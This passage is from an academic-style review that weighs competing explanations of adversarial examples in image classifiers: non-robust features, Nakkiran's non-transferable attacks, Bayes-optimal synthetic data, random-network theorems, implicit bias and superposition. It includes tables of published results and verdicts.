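| Too little capacity | Larger networks become robust without adversarial training | Failed | Three sizes of DINOv2 all collapsed under small perturbations |
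| Universal law | A smooth fit to noisy labels needs about nd parameters | Untested | Nobody has checked the noise and concentration assumptions on robust image networks |
| Universal law | Good robust ImageNet models need at least 10 billion parameters | Untested | 1 billion parameters gave 71.0%, but the forecast set no target accuracy |
| Scaling laws | A smaller network with more images beats the 2023 record at equal cost | Confirmed | 71.59% with 79 million parameters, 70.69% with 267 million |
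| Scaling laws | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% | Untested | The best result is 75.28% |
| Computational hardness | Robust learning on natural images is intractable | Untested | The proof covers a constructed task, and slow progress has other possible causes |

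## Are adversarial examples made of real but fragile features of the data?

Bubeck and colleagues' hard task becomes easy for an ordinary learner if each input carries a faint clue to its class, but an attacker can reverse that clue. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs already contain such clues, and that networks are vulnerable because they use them. If so, larger networks and more photographs won't make ordinary training robust, because a better learner only becomes better at using the faint clues.

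### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

Here E is the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst that an attacker can do to every image within the budget:

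E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A non-robust feature is useful by the first test, but the attacker can push its correlation with the label below zero.

Suppose a classifier has two measurements of each image. The first, shape, averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, a faint texture, averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Shape alone identifies the class 84% of the time and texture alone 98%. After scaling, shape has a usefulness of 0.71 and texture 0.89. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 lowers shape's usefulness to 0.57 and texture's to −0.89.

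The best linear classifier for clean images weights texture 40 times as heavily as shape. Its accuracy is 98.7% on clean images and about 8% under attack. A classifier that uses only shape has an accuracy of 84% on clean images and 79% under attack. Ordinary training produces the first classifier because it optimizes only for accuracy on clean images.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out a general version for two Gaussian classes that share the same pattern of variation. They calculated how much loss an attacker adds when a penalty C discourages long perturbations. A direction in which the data have variance v contributes

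(Cv/(Cv − 1))² − 1

Two directions with Cv = 5 contribute about 1.1 in total. If the same total variance is split unevenly, with Cv = 8.9 and 1.1, they contribute about 120. Nearly all of the damage therefore comes from directions in which the data hardly vary, which is also where Tanay and Griffin located it. They attributed what a network finds in those directions to accidents of the training set, while Ilyas and colleagues hold that the directions contain real evidence about the class.

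### Rebuilding the training set

If fragile features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to select which ones to keep. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose another image at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until the adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. They then gave the altered image the original's label. Features that the adversarially trained network ignores should be useless for predicting this label, since they come mostly from the randomly chosen image.

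They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on real photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the selector. The budgets in the table are L2 distances.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 0.25 | Under attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
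| Ordinary, rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that ordinary training doesn't always produce a fragile network. This counts against any claim that a standard component, such as gradient descent or a particular architecture, causes adversarial examples regardless of the data. But at a budget of 0.5, training on the rebuilt images gave less than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and real images. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained on the rebuilt images kept 62.49% accuracy on new rebuilt images and 48.27% on real ones.

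The robust network might also have passed on its robustness through the images in some other way. Networks with different architectures gave the same results, so the images don't simply encode one network's weights. But the images still came from a robust network, and the experiment can't fully distinguish between the effects of what that network removed and what it added.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack. They measured 18.93% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original figure. Accuracy against L-infinity attacks of 4/255 was 12.37% in one comparison and 3.52% in another. These perturbations can have an L2 length of 0.87, so the larger attack may explain some of the drop. Even so, a network trained on rebuilt images is only slightly robust at the budgets researchers normally use.

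### Learning from photographs with wrong labels

The better-known experiment tested the opposite claim, that fragile features alone are enough to classify photographs. For each CIFAR-10 training image, say of a bird, Ilyas and colleagues chose another class, say "cat". They used PGD to find a perturbation of L2 length 0.5 or less that made an ordinary network classify the image as a cat. Then they labelled the perturbed image "cat", though a person would still see a bird. They trained a new network on these relabelled images and tested it on clean photographs with correct labels.

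A person who learned from these images would learn the wrong names for everything. The new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was far above the 10% expected from guessing, and it was higher still on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
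| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is better evidence, even though its figures are lower. When the target class is random, a picture of a bird can have any label, so the visible bird doesn't help the new network predict the label. The network can then learn from any correlation that the perturbation creates, including a faint trace of a robust feature.

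*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because an attacker who can change it by only 0.1 can't reverse its sign. If the images are labelled at random, the feature averages zero among those labelled "cat" and among those labelled "dog". The attack then shifts each image's feature toward its assigned label, so the averages become 0.1 and −0.1. A new network can learn from this small difference that positive values mean "cat", and it will then classify clean images correctly without using any fragile feature.

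With shifted labels, every image labelled "cat" started as a dog. The perturbation moved its feature value only from −1 to −0.9, so a network that relies on this feature learns that negative values mean "cat" and misclassifies clean images. Robust features therefore lower the score in the shifted version, and only features that the small perturbation reversed can raise it.

Goh (2019) confirmed the leak in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculating that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy that a network reached when trained on random labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the finding and replied that they had designed the shifted version partly to deal with this problem.

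Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the new network had learned from the perturbations or from the visible objects. After training on the shifted set, it gave the true label for 43.7% of clean test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. When they used a robust network to make the perturbations, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Small changes can't alter a robust network's answer on most images, so those perturbations contained little of the target class, and the new network learned to give the visible objects the shifted labels. The network trained on perturbations from the ordinary network was also 44% accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of the usual test images.

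### Brittleness or useful features

Engstrom and colleagues describe two situations that could produce adversarial examples. In the first, the network gives a large weight to a pattern that sways its output but is unrelated to the classes in new photographs. In the second, the network relies on a pattern that does predict the class, and the attacker reverses it.

Training on relabelled images distinguishes the two explanations. If the perturbations contained only meaningless patterns, a new network would learn to associate those patterns with the labels and do no better than guessing on clean photographs, which lack them. The 43.7% accuracy therefore rules out innate brittleness as the whole explanation of attacks made with PGD. It also counts against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that overfitting causes adversarial examples, because patterns peculiar to the training set would not help classify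 new photographs.

The result is less of a problem for the linear account. In a linear classifier, the most damaging perturbation is ε · sign(w), which gives the sign of every weight. A new learner could recover much of the classifier from such perturbations, and it would be accurate if the classifier was. Gorton and Lewis offer another interpretation of the result, based on superposition.

Eric Wallace raised a similar objection in his comment on the paper. He showed that networks can learn from many kinds of wrongly labelled data, and suggested that the perturbed images merely transfer the first network's knowledge to the second. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. If a network labels a horse on green grass "frog", a second network trained on that mistake can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is true often enough to be useful. The transfer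 works only if the first network's features help to classify real photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is easier to satisfy than their experiment. A network could compute a robust shape score and add 1,000 times the value of some pattern that is practically absent from natural images. The sum would predict labels as well as shape does, but adding a trace of the pattern to an image could reverse it. The sum therefore meets the definition, even though its fragile part contains no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a loophole of this kind, which Goh had pointed out. Their shifted-label test closes it, because the attack would change only the meaningless pattern and leave the shape score tied to the wrong label.

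### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers the definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features by its standard. He also showed that innately brittle adversarial examples exist alongside the useful kind. He trained one ResNet18 as the target of the attack and ten more from different random starting points. His attack changes an image x to reduce

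L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

where f is the target network and the fᵢ are the other ten. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer. The second keeps the other networks on the right answer, so the attack has to use weaknesses that f doesn't share with them.

The attack worked about as well as PGD on the target network but almost never fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with perturbations from both attacks.

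| Attack and budget | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Retrained: true labels | Retrained: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how often the retrained network gave clean test images their true label and how often it gave them the shifted one. After training on examples from Nakkiran's attack, the network called the visible objects by the wrong names and had learned nothing that helped it label clean photographs correctly. Nakkiran's L2 budget is five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, but his L-infinity budget is the usual one for CIFAR-10, so these examples don't depend on unusually large changes.

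The retraining result is harder to interpret because the second term, which keeps the other ten networks on the true class, may add fragile features of that class to the image. A picture of a bird labelled "cat" would then contain extra evidence for "bird", and a network trained on it would learn the shifted labels even more firmly. Accuracy on the true labels is well below the 10% expected from guessing, which shows that the images actively mislead the new network. This possibility doesn't weaken the main finding, because a perturbation that fools one network and almost no others can't consist mainly of features that they all use.

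Nakkiran also built a task in which only overfitting could cause adversarial examples. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. After one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the same network was robust. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns the same mechanism: if a network memorises noise, its output must change sharply with small changes to some inputs.

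### What the account claimed

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that models will therefore remain vulnerable after researchers have fixed every bug in them. Nakkiran's examples are compatible with that claim.

The original paper sometimes went further. Its central statement calls vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features", which many readers took to cover every case. A footnote in the published version allows for other causes and cites Nakkiran's examples. The claim that fragile features cause all of the vulnerability is false, but there is good support for the narrower claim that they cause some of it, which doesn't specify how much comes from each source. A network with all its fragile features removed might still be vulnerable to attacks like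 Nakkiran's.

Nakkiran's results also support the account's explanation of why adversarial examples carry over between networks. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed that networks trained on the same kind of data learn the same fragile features. If so, the perturbations that carry over should be the ones networks can learn from. They had trained five architectures on the shifted images made with a ResNet-50, and the architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's examples did not carry over, and networks learned nothing from them. Engstrom and colleagues report that these examples fall on the same trend line. This is better evidence than the original five points because Nakkiran was trying to find an exception to the account.

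### Why perturbations can teach

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first mathematical explanation of the relabelled-data result. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained on images that are almost at right angles to one another. The boundary of such a network is linear, and the most damaging perturbation of any image points along

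λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_N y_N x_N

where the xₖ are the N training images, the yₖ are their labels (+1 or −1) and the λₖ are positive weights. If the weights were equal and the classes the same size, this sum would point along the difference between the two class averages. What looks like noise is a blend of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted.

A second network trained on the perturbed images has a boundary with two parts. One comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. The other comes from the perturbations and equals the first network's boundary multiplied by ε. If the labels are random, the contributions of the visible images largely cancel, while those of the perturbations add up. For a typical test image, the part from the perturbations is larger by a factor that grows as √N, so the second network gives the image the same label as the first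 network does.

CIFAR-10 can't satisfy this proof's assumptions, because at most 3,072 images of its size can be at right angles to one another and it has 50,000. The proof also allows only perturbations that shrink as the training set grows. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes both restrictions by assuming instead that the network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training. A perturbation is then a weighted sum of training images plus a small remainder, for any data. The required width grows with the square of the number of input dimensions, which for CIFAR-10 means millions of units, though about 100 were enough in the paper's experiments on Gaussian data.

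These theorems explain why a perturbation contains information about the classes, but not why that information should be fragile. A difference between class averages can be a robust feature, and the first of the two papers explicitly doesn't consider whether the features are robust. It fully covers only random labels, the version of the test in which robust features can leak. For reversed labels, the researchers also had to assume that ordinary networks concentrate on non-robust features, which is close to the claim in question.

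The first paper also reran both versions of the experiment on three datasets:

| Test accuracy on clean images | Random, L2 | Shifted, L2 | Random, L-infinity | Shifted, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

The CIFAR-10 figures reproduce the original finding with a different architecture and extend it to L-infinity attacks. Results with random labels can be misleading, however. On MNIST under L-infinity attacks, accuracy was 89.1% with random labels but fell to chance with shifted labels, so the 89.1% is not evidence that the network had learned fragile features.

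Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to images of pure noise, so that visible objects could neither help nor interfere. With L2 perturbations, networks trained on these images correctly classified about 28% of real MNIST digits and 30% of Fashion-MNIST clothes. They did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks may learn from perturbations made for photographs only when the perturbed images resemble photographs.

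### Learners that don't use labels

If fragile features are real properties of images, we might expect other kinds of learners to find them too. Li and colleagues tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. The researchers used each method to train networks on images rebuilt with an ordinary classifier and on images rebuilt with a robust one. The first set of images should contain only fragile features. The team then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal features and compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same method achieved on natural images.

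On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of that accuracy under every method. Fragile features kept 43% with contrastive learning and 31% in the worst case. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, fragile features kept 64.5% under supervised learning but only 14.1% under diffusion. Adversarial examples carried over well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, much like a backdoor, which is a meaningless mark planted in training images to trigger a chosen answer.

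The comparison with a backdoor is imperfect because the fragile features learned from relabelled images, unlike a planted mark, did predict the labels of clean photographs. Contrastive learning, masked modelling and diffusion also do little to make a model learn a faint pattern laid over a much more prominent picture of something else, because they don't use labels that would make the pattern useful. Their failure shows that these features are hard to find without labels, but the features could still predict labels, which is all that the definition of Ilyas and colleagues requires.

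Ilyas and colleagues explained why adversarial examples transfer between models by expecting any two models to learn similar fragile features. The results suggest that this holds only when the models learn in similar ways. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of vulnerability also assumes that classifiers are trained to maximise accuracy on labels. DINOv2 learned without labels and was just as easy to fool, so the explanation would need to be broadened to cover it.

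### Human eyes

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". For a network that maximises accuracy, ears and a tail are no more natural as evidence of a cat than an equally predictive texture that nobody can see. People chose the perturbation budget to match what they don't notice, so whether a feature counts as robust depends partly on human vision. On this view, adversarial training imposes a human preference on what the network may use, which lowers accuracy somewhat, rather than correcting a mistake about the data. Similarly, an explanation of a network's decision that makes sense to people must leave out evidence that the network used.

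Some experiments suggest that people can pick up some of this evidence. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled an ensemble of networks and showed the altered photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second. When people had to choose between two classes, the perturbations shifted their choices towards the class the attack targeted. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit, showed people two altered versions of a photograph, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels.

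This fits the idea that perturbations contain real information about the target class, since a meaningless quirk of one network would be unlikely to sway people in the intended direction. However, the perturbations only slightly shifted people's forced choices, and nobody mistook a clear photograph of one object for another, as networks do. The perturbations may also have added faint edges or textures that are weak versions of robust features, like the leak that Goh measured. The experiments indicate that human and machine perception are less sharply divided than the account suggests, but they don't show that people and networks use the same fragile features.

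### What the account leaves unexplained

The relabelled-data result is one of the most surprising successful predictions in this field. The prediction and its test appeared in the same paper, which would normally reduce its value, but two other groups have since reproduced the result. Several other facts that the account covers were already known in 2019: adversarial examples carry over between networks, robust networks are less accurate on clean images, and robust training needs more data.

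The account doesn't predict which features a network will rely on. In the shifted training set, the visible object predicts the label perfectly, because every bird is labeled "cat". Robust features were therefore as useful as any feature could be during training, yet the network of Ilyas and colleagues followed the fragile features 43.7% of the time and the robust ones only 16.2%. In Nakkiran's version with PGD at 8/255, the network followed the fragile features 23.7% of the time and the robust ones 40.4%. Usefulness alone can't explain either result, or why they differ. Engstrom and colleagues allow that some architectures may be unable to learn certain features, so which features a network learns must depend partly on the network and its training.

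The account is also hard to apply in advance. Researchers identify fragile features by attacking a network that already uses them. Nobody has a way to list the fragile features in a new dataset and calculate how vulnerable a network trained on it will be.

### Verdicts

| Account | Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | Perturbations alone can teach a network to classify clean photographs | Confirmed | 43.7% on CIFAR-10 with shifted labels, reproduced by two other groups |
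| Fragile features | Ordinary training is robust once the fragile features are gone | Partly confirmed | 21.85% at an L2 budget of 0.5, against 70.90% for adversarial training |
| Fragile features | Perturbations that carry over between networks are the ones that teach | Confirmed | A trend across five architectures, and Nakkiran's examples, which did neither |
| Fragile features | Any two models learn similar fragile features | Partly confirmed | Holds between supervised architectures, but poorly between methods of learning |
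| Fragile features, wider claim | All adversarial examples reverse useful features | Failed | Nakkiran's attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time and a new network 0.8% |
| Fragile features | People are insensitive to the patterns that networks use | Partly confirmed | People still recognise the images, but tiny perturbations bias forced choices |

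## Is the cause in the network and its training when the data permit robustness?

Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs contain fragile features that help to classify them, but they didn't show that an accurate classifier has to use those features. A network might rely on them because nothing else would be as accurate, or because of its own design and training. We can't tell which from natural photographs alone, since nobody knows how the best possible classifier for them would behave. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, therefore made images for which they could calculate the best classifier, and checked whether ordinary training found anything like it.

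### Images with a known best classifier

Richardson and Weiss started from MNIST digits and CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled for attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. For each class in a pair, such as smiling and not smiling, they fitted a probability model called a mixture of factor analysers, which covers the class's data manifold with many flat patches. Along a patch, images vary widely in a few directions (10 for faces, 6 for digits) and only by a little noise in all others. They then drew new images from these models for training and testing. The new faces are somewhat blurry, but they are varied and clearly faces.

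The models give the probability of any image x under each class, p₁(x) and p₂(x). If the classes are equally common, the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate, chooses the class under which the image is more probable. Its accuracy was close to 100% on all 15 tasks, 12 with faces and 3 with digits. An attacker can search for adversarial examples against it just as against a network.

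### When the best classifier is fragile

Whether the best classifier is robust depends on how the variances of the two classes compare. If two round Gaussian clusters have the same spread and their centres are a distance D apart, the best boundary lies halfway between them. When the spread is small compared with D, nearly every point is about D/2 from that boundary. Richardson and Weiss proved a similar result for their image models. If every patch has the same small noise and the same variances along its main directions, nearly every image is at least D/2 from the boundary, where D is now the shortest distance between patches of different classes.

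An asymmetry between the classes can make the best classifier fragile. Suppose that along one direction both classes have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 0.01 in one class and 1 in the other. The two classes are equally likely at about 0.03 on either side of 0, so the best classifier assigns everything within that band to the narrow class. It is right about 99% of the time, yet a change of about 0.03 can move any member of the narrow class out of the band. The narrower that class is, the smaller the change needs to be. The new prediction is the best one for the changed input, because an input outside the band is more likely to come from the wide class. Richardson and Weiss still count the attack as a success, because they use the changed-prediction definition.

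None of these results depends on the number of input dimensions. The best classifier can be fragile in two dimensions and robust in 49,152, the number used in one of the face experiments.

Richardson and Weiss made symmetric versions of their datasets by giving every patch the same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and asymmetric versions by adding one component with much broader noise to each class. An attacker needed an average L2 perturbation of 3.3 to fool the best classifier on symmetric male and female faces, but only 0.9 on the asymmetric ones. Perturbations averaging less than 1.5 were almost invisible on faces, while those around 3 visibly changed the face. The theory also predicted roughly the right perturbation for the symmetric faces, 3.1, which is half their average distance of 6.2 from the nearest patch of the other class.

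### What the learners found

Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on the symmetric datasets. They also trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), like those of Tanay and Griffin, and RBF SVMs, which classify a new image by comparing it with stored training images. Closer images get more weight, so the boundary can curve. The table gives the average L2 length of the successful attacks on five of the tasks.

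| Task | Best classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The networks classified 98% to 100% of clean images correctly on all 15 tasks, but they were always easier to fool than the best classifier. On faces, the perturbations that fooled them were about a quarter as long as those that fooled the best classifier. The difference was much smaller on digits.

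For these datasets, the results rule out several explanations. High-dimensional geometry can't be the cause, because a robust classifier exists. A shortage of data can't be the cause, because the RBF SVMs learned fairly robust classifiers from the same images, and the networks did not become significantly more robust with up to a million newly generated images. Making the networks wider or deeper did not help. Learning a robust classifier was also computationally feasible, because RBF SVMs are a standard method. That leaves only one of the four possibilities that Bubeck and colleagues set out, a poor choice of algorithm.

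Adversarial training did not close the gap. Richardson and Weiss tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a parameter that trades accuracy against robustness. Only one value of the parameter produced a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than the RBF SVMs.

The RBF results need some caution. The RBF SVMs' accuracy on clean images ranged from 86% to 100%, and their robustness depended on how quickly a training image's influence fell with distance. If it fell too slowly, the SVM behaved much like a linear one. The averages cover only successful attacks, and the attack failed on up to 26% of the images. Richardson and Weiss also used a simpler attack on the SVMs than on the networks. A stronger attack might find shorter perturbations, although they got similar results when they repeated some of the tests with the stronger attack.

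### Equally accurate classifiers

Richardson and Weiss present their results as quite different from those of Ilyas and colleagues, because the networks were fragile even on symmetric data. But data with a robust best classifier can still contain fragile features. Suppose two classes differ by 0.1 in each of 10,000 pixels, and each pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best classifier uses all the pixels, and fooling it takes an L2 perturbation of 5. A classifier that uses only one pixel is about as accurate, because any single pixel identifies the class almost perfectly, but changing that pixel by 0.05 is enough to fool it, which is a perturbation one hundredth the size.

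The networks may therefore have relied on real but fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. But the experiment contradicts their argument that networks use fragile features because training rewards accuracy. A robust classifier was at least as accurate here, so something else in the training must have favoured the fragile one.

### From generated faces to photographs

On real CelebA photographs, too, small perturbations fooled the networks and the linear SVMs, but only visible changes fooled the RBF SVMs. The RBF SVMs were between 0.3 and 5 percentage points less accurate than the networks on the five attributes tested. Richardson and Weiss also trained classifiers to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and deer. The RBF SVMs were again the most robust, but their accuracy was 7% lower on average. The RBF networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tried in 2014 were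 also less accurate. These experiments therefore don't show that classifiers of natural photographs can gain this robustness without losing accuracy.

The generated faces resemble real ones closely enough to be useful. Networks trained only on symmetric generated faces were about 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real ones. But Richardson and Weiss chose to give the classes equal noise, which is the condition that makes the best classifier robust. They accept that real classes may differ in variance, in which case the most accurate classifier could be fragile. The generated images are also blurry, so they lack much of the fine texture that might carry fragile features in natural photographs.

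### Networks that have learned nothing

One possible culprit is the starting point. Training begins with random weights, and a series of theorems shows that random networks are already easy to fool. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the one before. For an input x with d numbers, a perturbation of roughly

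‖x‖/√d

is enough to change the answer, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Later papers removed the condition on width.

The √d comes from the same cancellation as in the linear account. With random weights w, the score w·x is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, so a perturbation of length ‖x‖/√d along w is enough to reverse its sign. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, √d is about 55, so the perturbation is less than 2% of the image's length. Its length, ‖x‖/√d, is also the image's root-mean-square pixel value, which is around 0.5 for a typical photograph and close to the usual L2 budget.

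Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights across the image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that perturbations of the same order fool them too, and that a single gradient step finds one with a probability of at least 95%. A simplified version of their argument, in which the attacker follows the gradient continuously, needs three facts about a random network with a single output, whose sign gives the class:

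- The output at the original input has a size of at most some constant a.
- The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long along the whole path. Following it for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. The full proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from layer to layer, and a smooth response function in each unit. The last condition excludes ordinary rectified linear units, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for them too.

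These theorems do not apply directly to trained networks. An untrained network's answers are arbitrary, so changing one does not cause an error in the usual sense, and training replaces the random weights that the proofs depend on. At most, the theorems suggest that vulnerability is present from the start and remains wherever the training objective does not favor removing it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some support for this. Ordinary training flattened the loss around training images, but the loss around test images was still steeper for larger images, as it is in an untrained network.

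Two other results limit what the random initial weights can explain. The proof works because the gradient hardly changes over the length of the attack, but in the ordinary ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked, it changed so much that twenty small steps were far more damaging than one large one. A linear SVM's training problem has a single best solution, so the trained SVM doesn't depend on random initial weights, yet on Richardson and Weiss's data it was even more fragile than the networks.

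### Averages of many features

When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, a training method's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias. Vardi and colleagues (*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, 2022) and Frei and colleagues (*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, 2023) attributed adversarial examples to this bias. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that gradient descent can lead to a network that small L2 perturbations fool, even though robust networks exist for the same task. Frei and colleagues called the bias a double-edged sword because it also produces perfect accuracy on clean inputs.

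In the proof by Vardi and colleagues, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. The attack direction is

y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_m x_m

where the xᵢ are training examples and the yᵢ are their labels, +1 or −1. If the examples overlap little with one another, moving an input in this direction strengthens every unit that votes for the positive class and weakens every unit that votes against it. The formula closely resembles the one that Kumano and colleagues later derived to explain why networks can learn from perturbations.

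*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes the bias in terms of features. It proves that each hidden unit learns a weighted average of several useful features in the setting it studies, and argues that this is a key reason deep networks aren't robust.

A network that averages over clusters can be much less robust than the data permit. Suppose the data form k clusters, half of them in each class, with centres that all have length R and lie at right angles to one another. A network can classify them with two units, each with weights equal to the sum of one class's centres. A perturbation of length R/√k then changes the classification of an input at a cluster centre, by moving it slightly towards every cluster of the other class and away from every cluster of its own. Another network could have one unit per cluster, with a threshold that ignores weak matches. Fooling it takes a perturbation of length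 R/√2, half the distance between two centres. With 100 clusters, the two lengths are 0.10R and 0.71R. A network with 100 hidden units can implement either solution, so its size doesn't determine which one it learns. In Bubeck and Sellke's law, by contrast, a network is fragile because it has too few parameters for a smooth fit.

Other theorists, whom Richardson and Weiss cite, have shown that gradient descent favours classifiers with a large margin, but their margin is the network's score relative to the size of its weights. This is the same as the distance from an input to the boundary in a linear classifier, but not in a network with hidden layers, where the boundary can still lie close to the data when the margin is large.

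If averaging is the problem, finer labels should help, because a network trained to identify the cluster, not just the class, can't succeed by averaging the clusters of a class. Fine labels aren't sufficient, though. AlexNet was trained to distinguish 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, and Szegedy and colleagues still made it label all kinds of photographs as ostriches. But a single breed may form many clusters, depending on pose and lighting, so this result doesn't show how much finer labels would help. A fair comparison would train networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, some with coarse labels and others with fine ones.

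In a smaller experiment, Richardson and Weiss tested whether averaging over clusters is the only cause. They made two classes of images, each from noisy copies of a different photograph of a face. Each class has a single cluster, so there is nothing to average, and the best classifier is robust. A convolutional network trained on these images still learned a fragile classifier. Averaging over clusters can't explain this result, but a convolutional network may have other biases, and the proofs cover only much simpler networks.

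### Interference between features

A network that averages its features can no longer tell them apart. In superposition, a network keeps its features distinct but stores them along overlapping directions. If feature i has the direction fᵢ, a vector of length 1, and an activation of aᵢ, the network's reading of feature t is

aₜ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ·fₜ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is the interference, and it usually stays small because natural inputs activate few features at once. The network can learn a negative bias that cancels most of it. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, each with the sign that pushes the reading of feature t in the same direction.

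When k features are spread as evenly as possible over n dimensions, an input perturbation of length ε can shift a feature's reading by up to ε√(k/n − 1) through interference alone. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, as in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, this is 2ε, twice the shift an attacker could get by changing the target feature directly.

Each toy network learns to reconstruct its inputs after compressing them into its hidden units. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each input feature was active, because a network can store more features when they rarely occur together. They trained 30 networks, with each feature active from 100% of the time down to 10%, and attacked them with L2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. When they repeated the experiment with Elhage and colleagues'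 attack, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

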